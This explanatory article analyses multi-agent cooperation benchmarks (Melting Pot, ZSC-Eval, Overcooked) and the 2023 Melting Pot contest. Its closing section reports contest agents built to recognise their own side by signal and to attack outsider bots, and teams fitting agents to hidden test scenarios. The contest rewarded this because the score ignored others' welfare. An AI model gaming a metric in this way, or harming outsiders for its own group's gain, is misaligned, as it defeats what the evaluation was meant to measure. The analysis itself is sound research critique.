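Equality is only informative alongside the average, since four bots with equally low returns get a perfect 1. It also doesn't reflect how far a bot's return falls below zero, as the last two rows show. Leibo and colleagues say that Q is 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives 1/m for m bots, or 0.25 for four.

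In 2021, Leibo and colleagues used both measures to compare ordinary, self-interested agents with *prosocial* ones, which had trained on the whole group's average reward instead of their own. The bots usually received more reward with the prosocial agents, even though these agents generally had lower focal scores. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned properly, making them poor partners. Leibo and colleagues suspect a "lazy agent" problem, which can arise because an agent that shares in the group's reward is rewarded even when others do all the work.

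The prosocial agents usually didn't make the bots' returns less equal. In Chicken in the Matrix, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, they made the bots' average return much higher but also made the returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think equality fell because some bots found a cooperative player to exploit and others didn't.

These results leave out zero-sum games. They also leave out every resident-mode scenario, because those had too few bots to measure reliably. So the comparison doesn't show how a large group of self-interested agents treats a few outsiders, a situation where harm seems especially likely.

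A measure like this matters less in ZSC-Eval, because all players share the game's reward and an ego agent can't raise its own return at its partner's expense. But the partners also have preferences, which BR-Prox doesn't measure. If a partner is rewarded for fetching dishes and the ego agent always gets to them first, the score stays the same as long as the soups go out at the same rate, though a person might find such a teammate annoying. Wang and colleagues know every partner's reward weights, so they could report how much of its own altered reward each partner earns, much as Melting Pot can report its bots' returns.

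Both suites also add up rewards over a whole game, so their scores don't show when in the game an agent did well. One ego agent might earn nothing in the first half while it works out what its partner is doing, then play perfectly in the second half. Another might earn reward at half the best response's rate throughout and never adjust. Both could get a BR-Prox of 0.5, although the first would probably be the better partner in a longer game.

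## What Melting Pot's scenarios showed about trained agents

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues published the first Melting Pot results, which covered three learning algorithms. A3C was a well-established general method, and V-MPO was a newer one that did very well on single-agent benchmarks. OPRE was the only one designed for several players. They trained each algorithm once on each of the 21 substrates, for a billion steps per agent. They also trained prosocial versions, which shared the group's reward, for every game that wasn't zero-sum.

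V-MPO had the highest average score in the test scenarios, followed by OPRE and then A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, and V-MPO's lead came from competitive ones such as King of the Hill.

### Cooperators that had never met a defector

Some agents did well in training and badly with the bots. Leibo and colleagues give two games as examples, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky. In Stag Hunt, players collect "stag" or "hare" resources before they confront each other. A player who has collected only one kind earns the following:

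| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 2 | 2 |

Hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only if more than half of the co-players hunt stag. If a quarter of them do, a stag hunter earns 1 on average and a hare hunter earns 2.

In self-play, the prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE scored about as well as the selfish versions. With unfamiliar bots, the prosocial agents' scores fell closer to those of a random agent. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

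The payoffs suggest how this could happen. When one of two stag hunters switches to hare, its own reward drops from 4 to 2, but the pair's average drops from 4 to 1. Sharing the reward therefore discourages hare hunting more strongly, so a prosocial group probably gives it up sooner, and its agents then have no hare hunters to practise with. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The equivalent of a defector in that game is presumably a player who always insists on its own preference.

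### When sharing the reward helped

In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Suppose one of the seven players cleans the river, and the others eat seven extra berries as a result. A selfish cleaner gets no reward from them, but a prosocial one gets a reward of 1, the same as everyone else, so it has a reason to keep cleaning.

Prosocial agents still scored lower overall. A shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. Leibo and colleagues concluded that a population would have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

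Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiment for version 2.0 in 2022, with three training runs per substrate. They found the same result in Clean Up, but prosocial agents were now among the best in Stag Hunt, as well as in the prisoner's dilemma and two of the Commons Harvest games. They don't explain the reversal, and too much had changed to identify a cause, including the scenarios and the training settings. The 2021 Stag Hunt result also came from one training run per algorithm, so it may partly have been bad luck.

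Later scores from a single game show how much depends on the algorithm. In Commons Harvest: Open, apples stop growing back if players strip a patch bare. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares selfish and prosocial agents in the game's two official scenarios. ACB is the new name that Agapiou and colleagues gave to A3C, and the PPO agents are the paper's own:

| Algorithm | Average score, own reward | Average score, shared reward |
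|---|---|---|
| ACB | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| OPRE | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.39 |

On the same map and with the same bots, sharing the reward helped ACB a little and hurt the other two badly. Prosocial training risks the overfitting that Leibo and colleagues described, but doesn't always cause it.

### Specialists that needed each other

In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions running. Leibo and colleagues found that OPRE's agents did well there in self-play and in the ordinary scenarios, but universalization mode revealed that some of them were specialists.

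Ordinary scenarios can easily miss such specialization. Suppose half of the agents tend one cycle and half tend the other. If the software draws five focal players independently, all five have the same specialty only about 6% of the time. In universalization mode, copies of one agent fill every slot, so all players have the same specialty in every game and the other cycle stops.

A customer who buys several copies of one agent will face this problem immediately, but it will rarely arise in a population whose members always work in large mixed groups.

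### Why the ranking changed

The ranking of the algorithms also changed in 2022. ACB, which had been last as A3C, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE.

Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was PopArt, which rescales an agent's estimates of future reward so that the same training settings can work in games with very different reward sizes. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, but all three algorithms had it in 2022. The explanation is plausible because ACB and V-MPO then differed only in the formula that training minimises. A direct test would compare ACB with and without PopArt, with everything else the same.

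Agapiou and colleagues are less sure why OPRE fell to last place. PopArt may have helped it less than it helped ACB, and the new scenarios may have been harder for it. The team also had to retune the agents after moving to different hardware. Their version of OPRE averaged its information about all the other players during training, which probably loses a lot of detail in large groups.

The ranking compares particular implementations, so it is weak evidence about the ideas behind the algorithms. A component unrelated to co-players may have mattered more than OPRE's design for dealing with them. A new method that beats the 2021 version of A3C may do so only because that version lacks PopArt. Agapiou and colleagues say they did not tune each algorithm carefully, and they encourage other researchers to run their own baselines.

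### Games where every algorithm stayed near random

In 2022, all of the algorithms still scored close to random in the scenarios for Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag. Low scores like these can mean that agents never learned the game, rather than that they have trouble with unfamiliar bots. In 2021, for example, no agent beat random play in the cooking games even in self-play.

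Later work made progress on Running with Scissors, the rock, paper, scissors game. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) introduced an agent that uses a large language model to reason about what its co-players are doing. These are its average rewards in some of the suite's scenarios:

| Scenario | Hypothetical Minds | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, mix of rock, paper and scissors bots | 50.8 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
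| Two players, scissors bots | 63.8 | −4.2 | −0.3 |
| Eight players, scissors bots | 32.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Eight players, scissors bots that switch after two rounds | −2.6 | −2.1 | 0.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one scenario | 40.6 | 20.7 | 67.2 |

The near-random scores of 2022 therefore had more to do with the algorithms than with the scenarios being impossible. The comparison is uneven because a language model has already learned that rock beats scissors, while the other agents had to learn it from their rewards. The language-model agent also did no better than the others when the bots in the eight-player game switched, and OPRE clearly beat it in the prisoner's dilemma.

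### Newer methods, and what they were tested on

Researchers still report Melting Pot scores, but some of these don't involve unfamiliar co-players. *CoDreamer* (2024), which introduced agents that communicate while learning a model of their environment, deliberately left out the test scenarios, so its results for mining, cooking and Daycare are training results.

*Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the first five official scenarios for each of five substrates. Its method, BiDist, addresses the problem that Leibo and colleagues had diagnosed in Stag Hunt. During training, BiDist replaces randomly chosen agents with stand-ins, which it alternately trains to imitate the learning agents and pushes to prefer different actions. If the agents have all become peaceful, for example, some of their stand-ins may become aggressive. In an experiment on Pure Coordination,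 stand-ins that only imitated gave similar results to RPM, an earlier method that stores old versions of the agents as training partners. Also pushing the stand-ins to prefer different actions improved the results, which supports the idea that agents need to practise with behaviour their own group wouldn't produce.

Averaged over the five scenarios for each game, four of the six methods scored as follows. MAPPO is a widely used version of PPO for several agents:

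| Substrate | MAPPO | OPRE | RPM | BiDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Coop Mining | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Chicken | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coins | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| **All 25 scenarios** | **0.66** | **0.58** | **0.57** | **1.00** |

BiDist came first in 22 of the 25 scenarios. But these scores only show how the six methods compare with each other, and RandNet, which seems to have learned very little, nearly always scored lowest. The high scores in Coins therefore don't show that any of the agents learned to cooperate, which none had managed in 2022.

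The other columns give another reason to be cautious about rankings. MAPPO has no special preparation for unfamiliar agents, yet it scored higher on average than OPRE and RPM. OPRE and RPM have nearly equal averages only because OPRE's advantage in Coop Mining offsets RPM's in the prisoner's dilemma. Excluding Coop Mining would put RPM ahead by 0.67 to 0.54, while excluding the prisoner's dilemma would put OPRE ahead by 0.68 to 0.52.

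*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also used official scenarios, the two for Commons Harvest: Open. Its method comes close to the flexible balance of selfishness and prosociality that Leibo and colleagues had called for. It trains agents with PPO but replaces the usual advantage with this one:

A*ₜ = Aₜ + βγ · (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ) · Σⱼ Aₜʲ

Here Aₜ is the agent's advantage at step t, and Aₜʲ is co-player j's. The number β sets the strength of the effect, and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes older events count less. The sum in brackets is positive if the game has gone better than expected for the agent so far, and negative if worse.

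Suppose βγ is 0.1 and an action gives the co-players a total advantage of 5. If the agent's past sum is 2, the action gets a bonus of 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1. If the past sum is −2, it gets a penalty of 1. So the agent learns to help others when things have gone well for it and to stop when they haven't. A prosocial agent gives the others' rewards the same weight in both cases.

The method averaged 1.63, against 0.94 for the best of the other algorithms. The difference is large, but the method's score comes from the best of ten training runs, whereas Agapiou and colleagues averaged their results over three. The scale is also slightly unclear, because the exploiter should score 1 but is listed at 0.83. The training games also mixed five current agents with two older copies, which matches the test's five focal players and two bots, and someone who didn't know the scenarios would have had to guess that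 split.

The two remaining studies departed further from the official protocol. Yang and colleagues tested their agent in their two-player version of Coop Mining, where it played 100 games with each of three official bots: a cooperator, a defector and a mixed type. It earned 213.5 on average, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for two rival methods that also generate training partners. These are raw rewards, so they can't be compared with the mining scores of Feng and colleagues.

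Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind ZSC-Eval, tested one scenario from each of six substrates in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*. Their agent adjusts part of its own network according to how the other players behave. In Clean Up, it earned 233, compared with 152 for RPM and 87 and 18 for two other methods. In Stag Hunt, it led RPM by only 14.6 to 13.7, well within the variation between training runs.

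It is unclear what these scores measure, because the main text describes training on all six substrates, while the appendix describes training on five and testing on the sixth. The appendix's procedure would test adaptation to a new game and new co-players at the same time. If the appendix is right, the agent that earned 233 in Clean Up had trained only on the other five games, which are all versions of the same resource-collecting game with different payoffs and have no river.

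## How the choice of test partners changes ZSC-Eval's rankings

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used ZSC-Eval to rank seven ways of training an ego agent. No method ranked first in every setting, and the ranking within a single kitchen could change with the kind of test partner.

| Method | Whom the ego agent trains with |
|---|---|
| Self-play (SP) | Copies of itself |
| Fictitious co-play (FCP) | A population of self-play agents from different random seeds, including earlier checkpoints of each |
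| Maximum entropy population (MEP) | A population like FCP's, whose members earn a bonus for making the group's actions more varied |
| Trajectory diversity (TrajeDi) | A population like FCP's, with an extra training term that makes its members' games unfold differently |
| Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) | Partners with sampled preferences, mixed with MEP partners |
| Cooperative open-ended learning (COLE) | A growing population, to which the method keeps adding agents that can work with its difficult members |
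| Efficient end-to-end training (E3T) | A partner that mixes the ego agent's own policy with random actions |

HSP, Yu and colleagues' method, makes its training partners much as ZSC-Eval makes its test partners. Wang and colleagues simplified two of the other methods by leaving out the part of E3T that models the partner and replacing a slow calculation in COLE with a ranking by reward.

ZSC-Eval tested ego agents from five random seeds with 20 partners in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages and Asymmetric Coordination, where it used 30. Each pair played 50 games, so a method's BR-Prox in a 20-partner kitchen comes from 5 × 20 × 50 = 5,000 games. ZSC-Eval also varied the training population size, using 12, 24 and 36 for most methods and 25, 50 and 75 for COLE.

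Nine kitchens and three population sizes give 27 rankings. HSP came first in 13 of them and MEP in eight, while self-play came last in 22. The comparison was unequal because self-play had only 10 million training steps, while the ego agents of FCP, MEP and TrajeDi had 50 to 100 million. Still, more practice with itself probably wouldn't have prepared self-play for unfamiliar partners.

### The comparison with people

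To check the rankings, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people and got valid data from 145, of whom 70 had played the commercial game. Each participant played games of about a minute with seven agents in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and the larger Counter Circuit. The agents came in random order, and participants could tell them apart only by the colour of their hats. Participants also ranked the agents by how well they cooperated, and these rankings generally agreed with the scores.

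The published comparison with other test partners covers five methods and leaves out TrajeDi and E3T:

| Kitchen | Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | SP | Correlation with people | Correlation without SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| | ZSC-Eval's partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | **0.90** | 0.80 |
| | Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | **0.90** | 0.80 |
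| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | **0.70** | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| | ZSC-Eval's partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| | Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | **0.60** | 0.20 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | **0.10** | −0.80 |

The correlations are *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

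r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranks one place higher with ZSC-Eval's partners than with people, and FCP ranks one place lower, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

With only five methods, a correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders, five correlate with the human ranking at 0.90 or more (the identical order and the four that swap two neighbours), and another five correlate at −0.90 or less. A random order would therefore produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, with probability 10/120. This gives an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The perfect match in Counter Circuit has a p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017.

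Even these figures overstate how well the rankings agree, because self-play came last with every kind of partner. A test that ranked self-play last and ordered the other four methods at random would have an average correlation of 0.50, and would reach 0.90 or more one time in six. The last column of the table therefore leaves self-play out.

ZSC-Eval's advantage over human proxies comes from one kitchen, Counter Circuit, and the rankings there differed only in the order of HSP and MEP. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval's partners and the proxies gave identical rankings. The evidence against self-play partners is somewhat stronger, since COLE ranked much higher with them than with people in both kitchens. But the two kitchens aren't independent tests, because the same people played with the same methods in both.

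### Later comparisons with people

A different group, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, used ZSC-Eval's method to select ten test partners per kitchen. Their agent, CooT, adapts to a partner by using a record of their recent games. They also had 36 people play in Coordination Ring, with eight games in a row for each agent:

| Agent | Return with ZSC-Eval-style partners | Return with people |
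|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 ± 10.0 | 40.5 ± 5.2 |
| MEP | 40.3 ± 3.5 | 53.0 ± 5.1 |
| CooT | 38.3 ± 3.7 | 63.5 ± 9.5 |
| Imitation of best responses | 26.2 ± 1.8 | 51.0 ± 3.8 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.4. Most of the disagreement involves the top three agents, whose returns with the test partners were too close to rank reliably. The imitation agent is a clearer case of disagreement, because it was far behind MEP with the test partners but nearly level with it when people played.

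HSP had the highest average with the test partners and the lowest with people. In the earlier study, HSP also ranked one place higher in this kitchen with ZSC-Eval's partners than with people. Both results would be expected if HSP benefits from training with partners similar to the test partners, but neither difference is large enough to establish this.

E3T's position also depends on the study. It came fifth or sixth in 19 of ZSC-Eval's 27 rankings. But when *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 80 people in the same two kitchens, it scored higher than FCP and every other method in the study. That version of E3T predicted the partner's actions, so the simplified version in ZSC-Eval may have ranked lower than the full method would have.

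Two studies from late 2026 found more agreement. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with many partners in many randomly generated kitchens. It scored highest with agents from other runs of its own method, with human proxies and with 73 people. Yang and colleagues had 66 people play with three of the agents they had tested on held-out partners, and the same agent came first. In both studies, the winner was the researchers' own new method, often by a wide margin. Results with a set of test partners may show a clear winner without ranking the other methods correctly.

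### Stronger partners are harder to match

Within ZSC-Eval's own pool, scores depended on the partners' skill. Wang and colleagues split the partners at the median of their self-play returns and called the upper half experts. Ego agents generally had a lower BR-Prox with the experts, and enlarging the training population improved their scores less with these partners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training methods don't produce enough varied, highly skilled training partners.

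The task itself may also explain part of the drop. An ego agent that can cook alone is already close to the best response to a partner who contributes little, but with a fast partner, the two cooks must coordinate to score well. A pool with more experts would therefore lower every ego agent's score even if the agents themselves stayed the same.

Self-play return is also a doubtful measure of a partner's skill. The cook that won't fetch onions can do well with the right teammate, but two copies of it would never make a soup. This split would count such a cook as weak, so the lower half probably includes some skilled specialists alongside the half-trained copies.

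### Some kitchens barely separate the methods

Wang and colleagues found little difference between the methods in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, two widely used kitchens where each cook has a separate area. Even self-play did well there. The methods differed more in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where the cooks share the whole floor and get in each other's way.

ZSC-Eval then made the game harder by adding recipes, with up to five soups made from onions and tomatoes, and by requiring closer interaction. In Bothway Coordination, both cooks have onions and pots, but only one side has the dishes and the serving area. In Blocked Corridor, the only connection between the two halves of the kitchen is one person wide. Both changes widened the differences between methods.

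Yang and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in their cooking game. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, all seven methods averaged between 18 and 25 points, with standard errors of 4 to 9. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the averages ranged from 28 to 126. The ranking also changed between kitchens. FCP beat MEP 142 to 116 in an open kitchen, but MEP was slightly ahead in the ring-shaped kitchen and in a hallway.

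*OvercookedV2* offers an explanation for why some kitchens are harder. Its experiments trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen and paired them with one another. A second set of agents also trained only with themselves, but their practice games started from positions that had come up between different agents:

| Kitchen | Self-play agent with itself | With agents from other runs | With agents from other runs, after practising from varied positions |
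|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Agents trained from unfamiliar positions did much better with unfamiliar partners, although they had never trained with one. Much of the difficulty in these kitchens therefore seems to come from agents playing badly in positions they have not seen. *OvercookedV2* concludes that the original game is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. That seems too strong if the goal is an agent that works with people, since people also create unfamiliar positions. But a high score in these kitchens is weak evidence that an agent can work out a partner's conventions.

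The two studies' results also differ on Forced Coordination. Self-play did well there with ZSC-Eval's partners, but in the *OvercookedV2* experiments it lost almost a third of its return when paired with agents from other training runs, and some pairs failed completely. Differences in training may explain part of this, but how hard a kitchen appears can also depend on the pool of partners.

Wang and colleagues saw a clear benefit from larger training populations only in the kitchens with several recipes, where there are more ways to cooperate. Some of that benefit may come from longer training, because the ego agents of FCP, MEP and TrajeDi trained for 50 million steps with 12 partners, 80 million with 24 and 100 million with 36. But longer training wasn't enough by itself, because FCP and COLE didn't improve when their populations grew from the middle size to the largest. Wang and colleagues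 point out that neither method explicitly makes its population more varied.

### Football gives only a rough ranking

For the football drill, Wang and colleagues used three random seeds and six test partners, who appeared in 168 combinations. With ten games per combination, each ego agent played 1,680 games:

| Method | BR-Prox | 95% confidence interval | Goals per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.40 |
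| HSP | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.40 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.85 | 0.38 |
| COLE | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.84 | 0.36 |
| E3T | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.74 | 0.31 |
| SP | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.24 | 0.09 |

Self-play is clearly last, since its interval ends far below where the others begin. The top five methods can't be ranked against each other because their intervals overlap almost completely, and TrajeDi leads COLE by only 0.06.

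E3T is a less obvious case because its interval overlaps with those of four of the top five methods. Two averages can still differ reliably when their intervals overlap. The margin of error for a difference between independent averages is roughly √(a² + b²), where a and b are half the widths of the two intervals. For E3T and FCP, this is √(0.075² + 0.065²), or about 0.10. The gap between them is 0.12, so E3T is probably behind FCP. The same calculation puts it behind MEP, HSP and TrajeDi, but not COLE. These conclusions are tentative because each method has only three training runs.

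Wang and colleagues describe the football ranking as similar to the one in the kitchens. Self-play and E3T do finish at the bottom in football, as they usually do in the kitchens. But TrajeDi, which has the highest football score, came first in only two of the 27 kitchen rankings.

### High scores without much cooperation

Wang and colleagues' human study shows, at most, that ZSC-Eval can predict which agents score well with people. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) asked whether high-scoring teams were actually cooperating. After a pilot with five students, they had 31 others play with COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP agents. The two kitchens were Forced Coordination, where neither player can make soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either can.

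They counted how often one player's action made a useful action by the other possible. For example, a person puts an onion on the counter, and the agent picks it up and cooks it. The handover counts only if the item ends up in a delivered soup and doesn't just pass back and forth. They also counted how often the agent ignored an item that the person had made available:

| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Useful handovers | Ignored | Forced Coordination: reward | Useful handovers | Ignored |
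|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between reward and useful handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that task reward reliably indicates cooperation only where the task requires it.

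The high correlation in Forced Coordination follows almost directly from the layout. Each soup earns 20 points and needs three onions and a dish from the other side, so it requires four handovers. The averages fit this closely: COLE's 56.9 points represent about 2.8 soups, which need 11.4 handovers, matching the table.

The low correlation in Counter Circuit is more informative, but handovers are only one form of cooperation. Two cooks who avoid blocking each other by walking in the same direction may cooperate well without passing anything. The person may also have put down some of the ignored onions for some reason other than handing them over.

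A test with a scripted partner avoids some of this ambiguity. In Counter Circuit, the partner helped in a simple and sensible way, by repeatedly placing onions on the central counter for the agent to cook. Over 50 games, MEP averaged 43 points and COLE 36, while HSP and FCP scored nothing. HSP didn't produce a single soup, although it had ranked first in this kitchen both with ZSC-Eval's partners and with Wang and colleagues' participants.

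The two groups of human participants also produced very different rankings in Counter Circuit. In Wang and colleagues' study, the order was HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE. In Biswas and colleagues' study, it was COLE, MEP, HSP, FCP, so the two rankings have a correlation of −0.8. ZSC-Eval's partners produced the same ranking as the first group, so their correlation with the second is also −0.8. Self-play partners, whose ranking matched the first group's least, have a correlation of 0.4 with the second. The second study was much smaller, and the agents may have come from different training runs. But if human rankings vary this much, agreement with one group can't validate a set of test partners.

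People also may not always prefer the agent that scores highest. In Jha and colleagues' study, E3T scored highest, but participants preferred agents that had trained in many different kitchens. Those agents bumped into people less often, and participants found them less frustrating. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), by contrast, preferences matched the scores. Participants preferred the new agents to self-play agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the only one where the new agents didn't score significantly higher.

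Researchers can measure some of these differences alongside the task score. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* tests seven methods with people in five kitchens, and also measures blocked moves per delivery and participants' ratings of how smoothly they worked together. ZSC-Eval could count blocked moves with its generated partners too, since counting them requires no human ratings.

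## What two contests showed about held-out co-players

Contestants want the highest score the rules allow, so a contest shows what a benchmark rewards as well as how well methods work on it. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a Melting Pot contest for the NeurIPS conference. Eight teams finished above the best baseline. The winner's agents followed hand-written rules. In one game, they identified each other by a signal and attacked everyone who didn't give it. In 2024 a second contest applied Melting Pot's test design to language models.

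### How the 2023 contest worked

More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. The contest used four substrates: Clean Up, the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from walls they have painted in their own colour. Each team submitted one focal population per substrate and could produce it by any method. A population could be a single policy run by all the focal agents.

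The organisers released 22 public scenarios, along with code and details of the bots in them, and kept another 51 scenarios hidden. Trivedi and colleagues report these numbers for the three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Games per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | All 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

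During the ten-day practice phase, teams could submit two entries a day, see their scores on the 12 hidden scenarios, and revise their agents. For the final evaluation, each team chose up to three of its earlier entries, and only the best one counted.

The teams had therefore already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the organisers drew the practice scenarios from the final 51, although AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, had described them as a new set with the same distribution as the final ones. A team that tried two versions of a rule and kept the one with the higher practice score was fitting its agents to part of the test, even though it never saw the bots' code.

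The contest used Melting Pot's usual score, the focal per-capita return, rescaled in each scenario so that the worst baseline from version 2.0 scored 0 and the best scored 1. AIcrowd averaged the scores within each substrate and then across the four substrates. Scores had no upper limit, so an excellent result in one substrate could make up for poor results in the others. For example, a team that scored 3.0 in one substrate and 0.4 in each of the other three would average 1.05, which is above the best baseline's score of 1.

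### Agents that recognise their own side

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate. Trivedi and colleagues attribute much of its success to the developers repeatedly watching how a policy did in different scenarios and adjusting the rules where it did badly. They think that this worked because people can easily understand these games, and that trained agents might have had the advantage in more complicated ones.

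In Territory: Rooms, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that paints walls. If a neighbour performed the same sequence, the agent treated it as being on its own side; otherwise, it treated it as a bot.

An agent could usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the rules also required two focal agents to both fire the painting beam when they first saw each other later. Focal agents used this beam only to signal, at most once for each of the eight other players, so anyone seen firing it more than eight times must have been a bot.

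The agents then claimed unpainted walls and walls that belonged to bots. From step 70, they also broke through walls to reach other rooms. When they could reach a bot, they tried to get it within range and zap it, which can remove a player for the rest of the game. They stayed out of the bots' line of fire, used the delay after a bot fired, and retreated when injured. A contest video shows two focal agents removing the only bot nearby and then sharing the territory.

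The winner's agents also coordinated in Clean Up, but for a more useful purpose. They walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners, and the others in the line became full-time apple pickers. Any agent that hadn't reached the wall by then became an extra cleaner. The cleaners could switch to picking apples if they had seen no dirt for 20 steps or if enough other players were in the water.

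The winner's agents all ran the same program but took jobs based on where they stood, so even seven copies would include two cleaners. This avoided Melting Pot's penalty on fixed jobs. The bots benefited too, since anyone can eat the apples that grow when the river is clean.

Another team, monkey_king, had its agents line up by step 30 and count themselves. With three focal agents, one cleaned and two ate. With four or more, one cleaned, one switched between the two jobs and the rest ate. An agent could sometimes also use the count to tell which bots it was with before seeing them do anything, because in the public Clean Up scenarios four focal agents always faced free riders and two always faced suspicious reciprocators. The team doesn't say whether it used this clue, and the organisers made it less reliable by varying the number of focal agents in the hidden scenarios.

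Recognizing each other could also help focal agents get bots to clean for them. In one Clean Up scenario, the bots would start cleaning once a focal agent did. The focal agents lined up to identify each other, got the bots to clean, and then only ate apples. Trivedi and colleagues don't think this is necessarily antisocial.

A signal also has to be implemented correctly. In Allelopathic Harvest, team rookie wanted its agents to mark themselves with blue, an unpopular colour, once the berries were all the same colour. But the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and found the mistake only on the last day. Its agents did poorly in that game.

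### Why the score rewarded attacks on bots

Because the focal score ignores the bots' returns, attacking them can pay. In this invented example, two focal agents and one bot share 30 painted walls, and each wall is worth 1 point to its owner:

| | Each focal agent | Bot | Focal per-capita return | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share the walls | 10 | 10 | **10** | 30 |
| The focal agents remove the bot and take its walls | 15 | 0 | **15** | 30 |
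| The same, but the fight destroys six walls | 12 | 0 | **12** | 24 |

Removing the bot raises the focal score even when the fight leaves the players with less in total. Team rookie thought agents in this game should be extremely aggressive but warned that fights within their own side would be very damaging. A reliable recognition signal makes this strategy much safer because agents can limit their attacks to outsiders.

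The bots in the hidden scenarios were a weak defence against this strategy. An agent that treats everyone without the signal as an outsider can follow the same rule with a familiar bot and with one its team has never seen. It doesn't have to work out what kind of co-player it has met, which is the skill the hidden bots should have tested.

Recognizing its own side could also help an agent in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates with everyone earns 3 from its own side, 3 from a cooperative bot and 0 from a defecting one. If it cooperates only with its own side, it still earns 3 there, but gets 5 from the cooperative bot and 1 from the defecting one, although bots that retaliate would reduce its later rewards. Two of the leading teams wanted to play this way. MeltingTeam found it too hard to tell from images which group a player belonged to, so it trained its agents to cooperate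 with everyone. Team rookie assigned each agent to either cooperate or defect, and protected the other focal agents by not letting its defectors start encounters.

The organisers had expected the scenarios themselves to prevent this. The Cooperative AI Foundation told entrants in its announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, that agents would need to cooperate to earn a high return. Trivedi and colleagues had limited the contest to scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, but these scenarios didn't necessarily require it to do so. They defined social welfare as the sum of all players' returns but didn't include it in the score.

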